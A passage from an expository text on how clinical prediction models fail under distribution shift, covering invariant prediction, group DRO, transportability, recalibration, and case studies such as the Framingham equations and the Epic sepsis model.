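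The drop in Indiana is uncertain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana. These results show that a high score on pooled data can greatly exaggerate how well a model will work elsewhere, but they don't show that pooling hospitals makes it work worse there.

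### Invariant causal prediction

Swapping the token on an X-ray would not change the patient's lungs. If a model's inputs are instead the full set of the outcome's direct causes, P(Y|X) stays the same under any change that doesn't act on the outcome itself. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this property to search for causes.

Suppose that training hours affect fitness and fitness affects race results, all measured as differences from the average:

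fitness = hours + noise with variance 1

race result = fitness + noise with variance 1

The variance of training hours is 1 in population A and 4 in population B. An analyst who wants to predict fitness, but doesn't know what causes what, fits a regression in each population with every possible set of inputs:

| Inputs | Population A | Population B | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | No |
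| Hours | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Race result | slope 0.67, error variance 0.67 | slope 0.83, error variance 0.83 | No |
| Both | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

In real data the figures never match exactly, so the analyst tests each set, usually at the 5% level, and rejects it if the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The analyst then accepts as causes only the inputs that appear in every set that passes. Here two sets pass, and hours is the only input in both. To get a confidence interval for the effect of hours, the analyst combines the intervals from all the sets that pass.

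The true causes form one of the sets, and the test wrongly rejects that set at most 5% of the time. When that set passes, the method can't select a false cause, because it selects only inputs that appear in every passing set. The probability of selecting a false cause is therefore at most 5%, even if the analyst doesn't know how the populations came to differ. But the method may miss true causes, and with only one population it finds none, because the empty set always passes. Each additional input also doubles the number of sets to test, so 20 inputs give more than a million.

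Relying on causes alone makes predictions less accurate in the training populations. In the example, adding race results to hours halves the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. If a third population races on unpredictable mountain courses, where the noise in race results has variance 9, the error of the two-input model rises to 2.5, while the error of the model that uses only hours stays at 1. The two models do equally well when that variance is 3, so leaving out race results improves accuracy only if the variance more than triples from its training value.

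The guarantee also depends on how the analyst divides people into populations. Peters and colleagues allow any division based on something the outcome doesn't affect, such as year of birth. If the outcome is fitness, comparing professional athletes with the public would break this rule, because fitness affects who becomes a professional, and the true causes could fail the test. The basic method also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes that analysts can rarely check from their data whether a search for causes has found the right ones.

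### Invariant risk minimisation

A single pixel of an X-ray is not a plausible cause of anything, so testing sets of pixels would be pointless. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning features from the pixels and requiring the features to have a stable link to the outcome. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

minimise the sum over training populations e of Rₑ(w∘Φ)

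subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training population e

Here Φ turns the inputs into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error in population e. With the usual measures of error, the condition means that people with the same features have the same average outcome in every training population. The condition can still hold if the scatter around that average differs between populations, whereas the basic form of invariant causal prediction would then reject the true causes.

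Each condition contains its own minimisation, which makes the problem hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, drops w and adds a penalty:

minimise the sum over e of Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (derivative of Rₑ(c × Φ) with respect to c, at c = 1)²

Φ now gives the prediction itself. The penalty is zero in a population if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error there. A larger λ gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy.

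Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on coloured images of handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into low and high. They deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, so a model that used only a digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. The colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in one training population and 80% in the other, but in only 10% in the test population, which was designed to reverse this misleading correlation. Compared with ordinary training, IRM lowered training accuracy from about 87% to 71% but raised test accuracy from 17% to 67%.

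### How many training populations it takes

With only a few training populations, a combination of unstable features can look stable by chance. Suppose a network extracts two scores from each X-ray, one for the token and one for the printed text. At hospital A, patients with pneumonia average 1 point higher than other patients on the token score and 3 points higher on the text score. At hospital B, the differences are 3 and 1. Neither score is stable, but their sum is 4 points higher at both hospitals. If the hospitals are otherwise alike, IRM will accept the sum. At a third hospital, where both differences are 1, the sum is only 2 points higher, so the model's probabilities are wrong. If the third hospital had been in the training data, IRM would have rejected every combination of the two scores.

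*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, proves a general version of this for linear models with normally distributed features. IRM is certain to find the stable predictor only if there are more training populations than unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that also uses unstable features can satisfy IRM's condition with a lower training error than the stable predictor. So a network with 1,000 features that reflect the hospital would need training data from more than 1,000 hospitals. For nonlinear models, the paper constructs predictors that come very close to satisfying IRM in training, yet behave like ordinarily trained predictors in populations that differ enough from the training populations.

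*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), by Pritish Kamath and colleagues, found a different fault, in the step from IRM to IRMv1. Their examples have two inputs and an outcome, each of which is either +1 or −1. Suppose that a symptom agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of patients everywhere, and that a marking on the image agrees with it in 80% of patients at one training hospital and 75% at the other. At a new hospital the marking agrees in only 10%. The table shows linear predictors fitted to unlimited data, with the full penalty for IRMv1:

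| Predictor | Weight on symptom | Weight on marking | Mean squared error in training | At the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Symptom only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

IRMv1 relies on the marking more than ordinary training does and has a larger error at the new hospital. Its penalty is zero for these weights no matter how often the marking agrees with the diagnosis, so adding hospitals would not help. This predictor would fail the original IRM condition, because patients with the same symptom and marking have different average outcomes at the two training hospitals.

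Defenders have partly answered both objections. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues argued in 2020 that IRM has no clear advantage under covariate shift but can have one when the inputs include effects of the outcome, a case where ordinary training stays biased no matter how large the sample is. Yining Chen and colleagues, including Rosenfeld, designed another algorithm. Under further assumptions about how the populations vary, the number of populations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of unstable features.

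Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the conditions under which such methods are sure to work cannot be verified with only a few training populations. They add that a method that removes unstable features may also discard stable information the model needs. They therefore recommend preserving that information and suggest that averaging several networks helps. Their theory still assumes that the training populations together cover the full range of the causes. The college athletes behind Watson's equation did not, because they were all about the same age.

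Diagnosis poses a problem that training on more hospitals would not solve. An X-ray shows the effects of pneumonia rather than its causes. If the hospitals differ only by label shift, then with the rates in Zech and colleagues' data, a lung shadow that means a 10% chance of pneumonia at NIH would mean about an 83% chance at Mount Sinai. IRM would therefore reject the shadow as unstable, along with the token. Restricting the model to causes would not help either, because, as Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, that approach suits predicting future disease from risk factors but not diagnosing disease from symptoms.

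### Transportability

Instead of searching for stable relations in the data, an analyst can use existing knowledge to decide which ones are stable. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of this, called transportability, from 2011. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Rules then determine whether a result from one population can be recalculated for the other, and with what formula. The simplest formula is

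P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks the new population, and do(x) means that someone sets x, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The analyst takes the result for each stratum z from the original population and averages them over the new population's mix of strata.

For example, suppose a training programme raises VO2max by 6 units in people under 40 and by 2 units in older people in a trial. If 80% of the trial's participants are under 40, the average effect is 5.2 units. At a gym where 30% of the members are under 40, it would be 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.2 units. The gym needs to know its members' ages but doesn't have to repeat the trial. The calculation is valid if age is the only difference between the trial's participants and the gym's members that changes the programme's effect.

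Pearl and Bareinboim also give a case where this re-averaging would be a mistake. Suppose z is a person's language skill, which matters only because it reflects age. If two cities have the same mix of ages but different language skills, the treatment has the same average effect in both, and adjusting for language would introduce an error. The analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies.

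Prediction doesn't involve setting x, so the formula has to use P*(z|x), the mix of strata among new people with inputs x. Ploddi and colleagues' version uses the overall mix, P*(z), which is correct only if z and x are unrelated in the new population. They also note that methods based on causal knowledge depend on the analyst specifying the causes accurately.

Butler and colleagues apply such diagrams to three medical problems to illustrate their use, without new experiments. In one, a model predicts whether a patient's dementia will become severe within two years. At a clinic that prescribes the drug donepezil only for advanced symptoms, a prescription suggests that dementia will soon be severe. A model trained there would greatly overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs. Butler and colleagues would normally drop the prescription from the model's inputs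 and rely on a biomarker. They would consider keeping it if a stress test showed little loss of accuracy, or if data from the second clinic allowed an adjustment.

Another of their examples is a hospital that admits only seriously ill people. Asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the general population, but a patient admitted without asthma usually has worse heart failure, so asthma appears to protect against readmission for heart failure. Berkson described this effect. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their probability of admission would remove it, but estimating that probability requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

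Their third example is skin-cancer images on which doctors have marked suspicious areas. One remedy is to edit out the marks before training. This would help less with the chest X-rays, where most regions of the image reveal which hospital it came from.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Causal prediction can itself be a way of preparing for the worst case. In the training-hours example, if race results could change without limit, any model that used them could have an unlimited error, so the model with hours alone would be the safest. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) usually considers a smaller range of changes. In group DRO, the developer divides the training data into groups g and solves

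minimise over models the largest, over groups g, of (average error in group g)

Suppose 90% of a sample are athletes who use 1,850 kcal a day at rest, and 10% are sedentary people of the same size who use 1,650. The model's only input is their size, so it predicts the same number for everybody.

| Prediction | Error for athletes | Error for sedentary people | Mean squared error in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
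| 1,830, best on average | 20 too low | 180 too high | 3,600 |
| 1,750, best for the worst group | 100 too low | 100 too high | 10,000 |

Protecting the smaller group nearly triples the average squared error. But that error would stay at 10,000 in any mix of the two groups, whereas a prediction of 1,830 would have an error of 32,400 at a gym with only sedentary members. The worst-case prediction has the lower error wherever more than 30% of people are sedentary. If the model also had fat-free mass as an input, it might predict well for both groups, with little trade-off between them.

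Differences in scatter between the groups can distort the result. Suppose that individual rates have an SD of 100 kcal among the athletes and 250 among the sedentary people. The sedentary group then has the larger squared error for any prediction between the two averages, so group DRO gives 1,650 and ignores the athletes. Arjovsky and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from each group's error. If the baseline is each group's unavoidable error, the answer returns to 1,750.

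A developer without group labels can minimise the error of the worst subgroup that makes up at least, say, 10% of the sample. This is the average error among the 10% of people the model predicts worst, many of whom may have wrongly recorded outcomes. The method covers only shifts with importance weights of 10 or less, so it would not have covered the public in the earlier x² example.

### Regularisation, balancing and the last layer

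In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on large neural networks. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. With the usual training settings, networks trained with either ordinary training or group DRO had an average accuracy of about 95% but classified only 41% of blond men correctly. The networks had fitted nearly all the training photographs, so every group's training error was close to zero and group DRO had no worst group to improve. Weighting fails in large networks for the same reason.

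Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the networks from fitting every photograph. Group DRO's accuracy for blond men rose to about 87%, while its average accuracy fell by just over one percentage point. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 38% for blond men, so the improvement required both group DRO and strong regularisation. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty.

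Later studies found simpler methods that do about as well. In 2022 Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with balancing, in which the developer samples every group equally often or discards examples until the groups are the same size. Balancing gave similar worst-group accuracy, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. But discarding examples can waste data. In Waterbirds, a standard set of 4,795 training photographs, the smallest group is 56 waterbirds shown on land, so four equal groups would total only 224 photographs.

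Polina Kirichenko and colleagues showed, also in 2022, that most of the network may not need retraining. They trained networks in the ordinary way, then refitted only the last layer, which turns features into a prediction, on a small held-out set with balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy was about 93% on Waterbirds and 88% on the celebrity photographs, close to group DRO's results. This suggests that ordinary training had already learned the useful features but gave the misleading ones too much weight. The method still requires group labels for the held-out set.

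Zech and colleagues' sample with 5% pneumonia at each hospital was a form of balancing, because it removed the link between hospital and disease. Compared with the most unbalanced sample, it lowered the AUROC at the training hospitals from 0.899 to 0.739 and raised it in Indiana from 0.641 to 0.732, though the increase is uncertain.

### Changes the worst case leaves out

Group DRO prepares a model for new mixes of the groups the developer has listed. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between Mount Sinai's scanners only when they looked through the images after training, so they could not have listed the scanners as groups beforehand. Indiana's patients are also not a mix of the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai.

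A misleading input can also improve predictions in every training group. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst group's error gives the same kind of solution as minimising some weighted average of the groups' errors. In the training-hours example, race results improve predictions in both populations, so group DRO would keep them and have an error of 2.5 on the mountain courses.

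Some methods combine worst-case training with causal knowledge. Ploddi and colleagues describe work in which the developer of a heart-disease model states that prescribing habits may change between hospitals, but the role of age or family history will not. The method then searches for a model that does well under the worst change in prescribing. This covers changes that never occurred in training, but only those that the developer listed. Ploddi and colleagues add that it isn't clear from the work how to select such a model in practice.

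Preparing a model for the likely mix of patients sacrifices less performance than preparing it for the worst one. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They weighted each hospital's patients to match the spread of risk in a published meta-analysis, which they assumed approximated such patients in general. In most cases the weighting made the predicted probabilities more accurate at other hospitals and hardly changed the ranking of patients.

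Bertsimas and colleagues present one version of these weights as a correction for concept shift. But the weight depends only on a patient's predicted risk, so two patients with the same inputs get the same weight even if their outcomes differ. The weights can change the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients, but they can't correct the model for a hospital where patients with the same inputs have a different risk.

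## Testing, recalibrating and monitoring in each new population

Every method described so far is meant to work without outcomes from the deployment population, but each relies on an assumption that only those outcomes could confirm. Many clinical statisticians would rather collect the outcomes. A hospital that records what happened to a few hundred of its own patients can measure a model's error directly, whatever kind of shift caused it, and can often correct much of that error.

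In the x² example, a small sample of local outcomes gives better predictions than reweighting a large training sample. Reweighting 10,000 athletes, without any outcomes from the public, gave a line with a mean squared error of about 4.5 on the public. A line fitted to outcomes from just 100 members of the public would have an expected error of about 2.1, and the best possible line has an error of 2.

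### Why a good test result doesn't travel

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a prediction model's good test result describes one group of patients, measured in one way, during one period. All three vary, so the model's performance must vary too, and even many good results don't guarantee that the next will be good.

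Patients differ between institutions, even similar ones. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Age and tumour size had different distributions even among the oncology centres within Italy. Measurements also differ between clinicians. When 40 clinicians recorded whether patients with ovarian tumours used hormonal therapy, the share recorded as users ranged from zero to about 20% across clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly than others. A hospital that measures an input more carefully than the developer did may get worse predictions, because the developer fitted the model's coefficients to rougher measurements.

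Researchers tested a model for predicting death from COVID-19 on 24 cohorts from 16 countries and found, on average, 65 deaths for every 100 it predicted. The 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new cohort, ran from 23 to 189, so a hospital about to adopt the model could not have known whether it would predict too many deaths or too few.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital's own test, which was run on last year's patients. Van Calster and colleagues accept this, so they recommend a local test before a hospital adopts a model and regular monitoring afterwards. They also acknowledge that consistently good results in tens of varied settings would be reassuring.

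### Calibration and ranking

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay high when the predicted probabilities are badly wrong, as in the pneumonia example. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome.

Decisions that depend on a risk threshold need a calibrated model. Suppose doctors offer a biopsy to men whose risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%. If a model gives 12% to men whose true risk is 6%, doctors will offer all of them a biopsy, even if the model ranks men perfectly by risk.

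Statisticians usually summarise calibration with two numbers. One is the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes, which was 0.65 for the COVID-19 model. The other is the calibration slope, b in the equation

logit(true risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. The COVID-19 model had an average slope of 0.50. Leaving a at zero, that slope turns predicted odds of 9 to 1 into true odds of 3 to 1, so a prediction of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a prediction of 10% to a true risk of 25%.

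A model's calibration can fail even when it still ranks patients well by risk. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers tracked its performance across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and at the end it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

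Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models to predict death among intensive-care patients at each of ten American hospitals and tested them at the others. The median AUROC in these tests was 0.80, only slightly lower than at the models' own hospitals. The median calibration slope was 0.85, so most of the models' predictions were too extreme.

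### Why AUROC falls in a more uniform population

A lower AUROC at a new hospital doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the model. Suppose a model gives every patient exactly the right risk at two clinics. The first is a general clinic, and the second sees only borderline cases:

| | General clinic | Borderline cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Half the patients have a risk of | 10% | 25% |
| The other half have a risk of | 50% | 35% |
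| Average risk | 30% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.56 |

No model with the same inputs could do better at either clinic. The AUROC is lower at the second because its patients differ less, so even correct predictions often give a higher risk to a patient who stays healthy than to one who falls ill. The narrow range of training hours among athletes lowered a correlation in the same way.

The new hospital can allow for this by calculating, from the predicted risks alone, the AUROC the model would have if all those risks were correct. At the second clinic that benchmark is 0.56, so an observed AUROC of 0.56 is no cause for concern, but one of 0.51 would suggest that the model ranks these patients badly.

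Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested 104 models of cardiovascular risk on data from clinical trials, whose participants tend to resemble one another. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trial data. Adjusting for the difference in patients raised the trial figure to 0.68, so the similarity of the trial participants explains about a third of the drop. The rest could come from overfitting in the original studies or from a different relation between inputs and outcome. Formal methods exist for separating these sources.

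### From a new intercept to a new model

Suppose a model's predictions average 10% at a new hospital and 20% of the patients have the outcome. The smallest correction adds a constant to every patient's logit:

logit p′ = a + logit p

If all the predictions are close to 10%, then a = logit 0.20 − logit 0.10 = −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81. Adding a multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25, so a prediction of 5% becomes 11% and one of 30% becomes 49%. The constant has to be larger if the predictions vary widely. For example, it is 0.91 if half the patients are at 2% and half are at 18%. The correction has the same form as the one for label shift, but the hospital takes the constant from its own outcomes and doesn't have to assume anything about why the rate is higher.

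If the predictions are also too extreme or too cautious, the hospital can rescale them:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

Neither correction changes the order of the patients as long as b is positive. If the order is wrong, the hospital can refit the model, which means estimating every coefficient again with the same inputs. If the inputs or the form of the model are wrong, it has to rebuild the model from scratch. Each step needs more local data than the one before. The table gives rough figures for a model with ten inputs:

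| Update | Numbers to estimate | Local patients with the outcome | Cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 20 to 100 | Predictions that are too extreme |
| Rescale | 2 | 100 to 200 | Wrong order |
| Refit | 11 | 100 to 200 or more | Missing inputs, wrong form |
| Rebuild | Depends on the method | Hundreds to thousands | Causes that nobody recorded |

The first two rows follow from the standard errors of a logistic regression when 20% of patients have the outcome. With 20 outcomes among 100 patients, the constant has a 95% margin of about ±0.5, which is small enough to distinguish 0.81 from zero. With 100 outcomes among 500 patients, the margin shrinks to about ±0.2, and the slope has a margin of about ±0.27 if the logits have an SD of 1. The third row uses an old rule of thumb of 10 to 20 outcomes per coefficient. In simulations published in 2014, Tjeerd van der Ploeg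 and colleagues found that flexible methods such as neural networks gave unstable results even with 200 outcomes per input, which would be 2,000 outcomes here.

Checking a model takes about as much data as rescaling it. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A clinic with 30 outcomes can do little more than shift the intercept, and refitting ten coefficients would probably make the predictions worse.

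Predictions of a quantity can be corrected in the same way. De Lorenzo's equation was on average 286 kcal a day too high for the sedentary men in Turkey and 387 too high for the women. If individual errors have an SD of about 150 kcal, a gym that measured 20 of its members could estimate the equation's average error for its membership with a standard error of about 34 kcal. But if the gym had equal numbers of men and women and errors like those in Turkey, it would subtract about 336 kcal from every estimate, which would leave the estimates about 50 kcal too low for men and 50 too high for women.

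### The Framingham equations

Cardiologists were recalibrating models long before machine learning reached hospitals. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a town in Massachusetts since 1948, and its equations predict coronary heart disease from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. They have the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(person's score − average score)

where S is the proportion of people with an average score who remain free of the disease. In 2001 Ralph D'Agostino and colleagues tested the equations on six other American cohorts. They worked reasonably well for white and Black people but overestimated the risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men and for Native American women. The researchers replaced S and the average score with each group's own values and kept the original coefficients, and the equations then worked well in these groups too.

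A 2004 study of about 30,000 Chinese adults found a much larger error. For the 10% of men with the highest predicted risk, the original equations predicted that 20% would develop coronary disease, but only 3% did. Using local values for S and the average score again removed most of the error.

This is an intercept shift on a different scale, since S and the average score together act as a single constant. It differs from standardising the inputs because the average score changes along with S. A group with high blood pressure still has a higher predicted risk if more of its members fall ill. The method works if smoking or high blood pressure multiplies the risk by about the same factor everywhere, and the results suggest this was roughly true.

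### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They counted a stay as flagged if the score reached the alert threshold before the sepsis began. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* lists their main results as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and seven out of eight flagged patients did not have it. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

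Other hospitals' results for this version ranged from an AUROC of 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The problem extends to Epic's other products. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that five of Epic's models had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than in Epic's own.

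Differences between patients only partly explain the sepsis model's performance. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also point to the sepsis labels, which didn't follow clinical criteria, and to the use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be much use.

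Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the change. The first version had the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second is a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records, with a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. For each one they chose the alert threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

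| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of visit, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The second version was better at every site. These results fit the argument for local training, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from it, because Epic also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis.

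The thresholds are stronger evidence for local testing than the AUROCs. Even after local training, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught far fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold. The AUROCs may be less informative about the model because they were highest at the two systems with the shortest visits, where many people came to the emergency department with minor problems and were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis.

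In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Retraining a model for veterans

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a model that predicts whether surgical patients will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after their operation. Its developers had trained it on Stanford patients, 14.7% of whom were still getting prescriptions then, compared with 34.3% of 397,150 Veterans Health Administration patients. The AUROC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among the veterans, and rose to 0.82 when the researchers retrained the model on veterans' records. The veterans' training set was nearly ten times as large as Stanford's, which may account for part of the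 improvement.

Before retraining, the AUROC was 0.68 for veterans with no opioid prescriptions in the year before surgery and 0.63 for those with at least one. A gap remained after retraining. Naderalvojoud and colleagues treat this as a disparity and suggest training separate models for the two groups.

The gap in AUROC is weak evidence of unfairness by itself, because patients who already take opioids may be more alike. The calibration results are stronger evidence. Among these patients, the Stanford model underestimated every risk below 60%, so doctors relying on it would have missed some of the people who most needed help. The researchers also report that the model became useful for this group only at decision thresholds of around 50%, compared with about 20% for patients in general. This is largely because of how common the outcome is in the group. If half of a group will have the outcome,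 it is hard to do better than treating everyone until the treatment threshold nears 50%.

### How often researchers test models elsewhere

Tests like these are still uncommon. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched the abstracts of papers on clinical prediction models for signs of a test on a different population. They found such signs in 1 of 33 abstracts from 2001 and 604 of 4,354 (13.9%) from 2025. These counts may include papers that only mentioned such a test. When they read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include one, 19% only discussed it as future work.

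In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 studies of intensive-care patients, only 14 of which had tested a model on outside data. The AUROC usually fell in these tests, but by very different amounts. One model's fell from 0.902 to 0.889 and another's from 0.787 to 0.656, while a third's rose from 0.940 to 0.951. The rate of kidney injury in the training data ranged from 3% to 85%, so the patients differed greatly between studies.

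A test at another hospital also has limited value if that hospital doesn't resemble the place where doctors will use the model. Alpers and Westphal support "targeted validation", in which researchers first define the intended patients and setting, then report how much those in the test differ.

### Monitoring a model in use

How soon a hospital notices a decline depends on how many outcomes it sees. At a hospital that does 500 heart operations a year and has the same death rates as in the EuroSCORE study, the model would predict 28 deaths a year at the start of the period, and about 20 patients would die. The number of deaths varies by chance with an SD of about 5, so a single year's figures would be weak evidence of a problem. By the end of the period, the model would predict 38 deaths and 14 patients would die, a gap of about four SDs, which any hospital should notice. Pooling data from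 several years or hospitals would reveal the error sooner.

Such drift affects sophisticated models too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of kidney injury in veterans' hospitals, where researchers trained logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks on patients from 2003 and tracked the models' performance until 2012. The rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk, though their AUROCs stayed near 0.75.

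Monitoring becomes harder once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, doctors treat them, and the treatment halves the risk. About 20 of them have the outcome, so the model appears to overestimate the risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates the model, similar patients next year will get a prediction of 20%. If doctors treat only people above 30%, those patients will go untreated and 40 out of 100 will have the outcome. A hospital can avoid this by recording who received treatment and adjusting for its effect, but it needs a good estimate of that effect from another source.

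### Tests on the inputs

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, but inputs are available from the first day. The hospital can use a two-sample test to check whether the new inputs could plausibly come from the training distribution. The test can use a classifier, as when estimating importance weights, or the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the same averages as kernel mean matching.

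These tests can catch a broken sensor or a change of units. They are less useful for judging whether a model still works, because in large samples they detect differences too small to matter. If each sample has 10,000 patients and the SD of age is 15 years, a difference of about five months in average age is statistically significant. Singh and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare their hospitals and found significant differences in demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results. But the median loss of AUROC was only 0.018, and in a quarter of cases the AUROC rose by 0.032 or more.

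Outcomes can even change in the opposite direction from what the inputs suggest. In the EuroSCORE data, the death rate fell, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare improved. An analyst who saw only the inputs would have expected more deaths, because patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack.

### Estimating accuracy without new outcomes

Weighted cross-validation already estimates a model's error in the new population from outcomes in the old one, provided that P(Y|X) stays the same. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this to a common complication, which is that doctors record an outcome only for the patients they decide to test. They multiply each tested patient's error by

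[q(x) / p(x)] × [1 / probability that a patient with inputs x gets tested]

Suppose half the patients at the old hospital have symptoms, and doctors test 80% of them but only 10% of the others. The model's squared error averages 0.20 for patients with symptoms and 0.05 for patients without. At the new hospital 20% of patients have symptoms, so the true average error there is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.08. The plain average over tested patients at the old hospital is 0.18, because eight out of nine of them have symptoms. The correct weights are 0.5 for a tested patient with symptoms and 16 for one without, and these bring the estimate to 0.08. However, the weighted estimate depends heavily on the few tested patients without symptoms.

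To reduce such problems, Ulichney and Coston also fit a second model that predicts the error from the inputs. They average its predictions over the new population and use the weights to correct that average. In experiments with intensive-care records, their estimates followed the true error more closely than methods that accounted for only one of the two problems.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, including one that Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022. If a classifier is right about 85% of people in a held-out training sample, the analyst finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds for 85% of those people. If its confidence exceeds that level for only 75% of people in the new population, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. Garg and colleagues also showed that no such method can work for every kind of shift, so each depends on assumptions about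 what has changed, even when its users don't state them.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single number. The analyst collects the model's errors on held-out people and finds the size that 90% of them don't exceed. Adding that amount to each new prediction and subtracting it gives a range that contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, even if the model is incorrect, provided that the new people come from the same population as the held-out people.

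For the athletes' line 6x − 8, 90% of the errors among athletes are smaller than 1.7. A range of ±1.7 around each prediction would contain the true value for only 36% of the public. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a version of this method for covariate shift, which gives each held-out error its importance weight before finding the 90% point. In this example, the range widens to ±9.8, which covers 90% of the public. The predictions are no more accurate than before, but users can now see how large the errors are likely to be.

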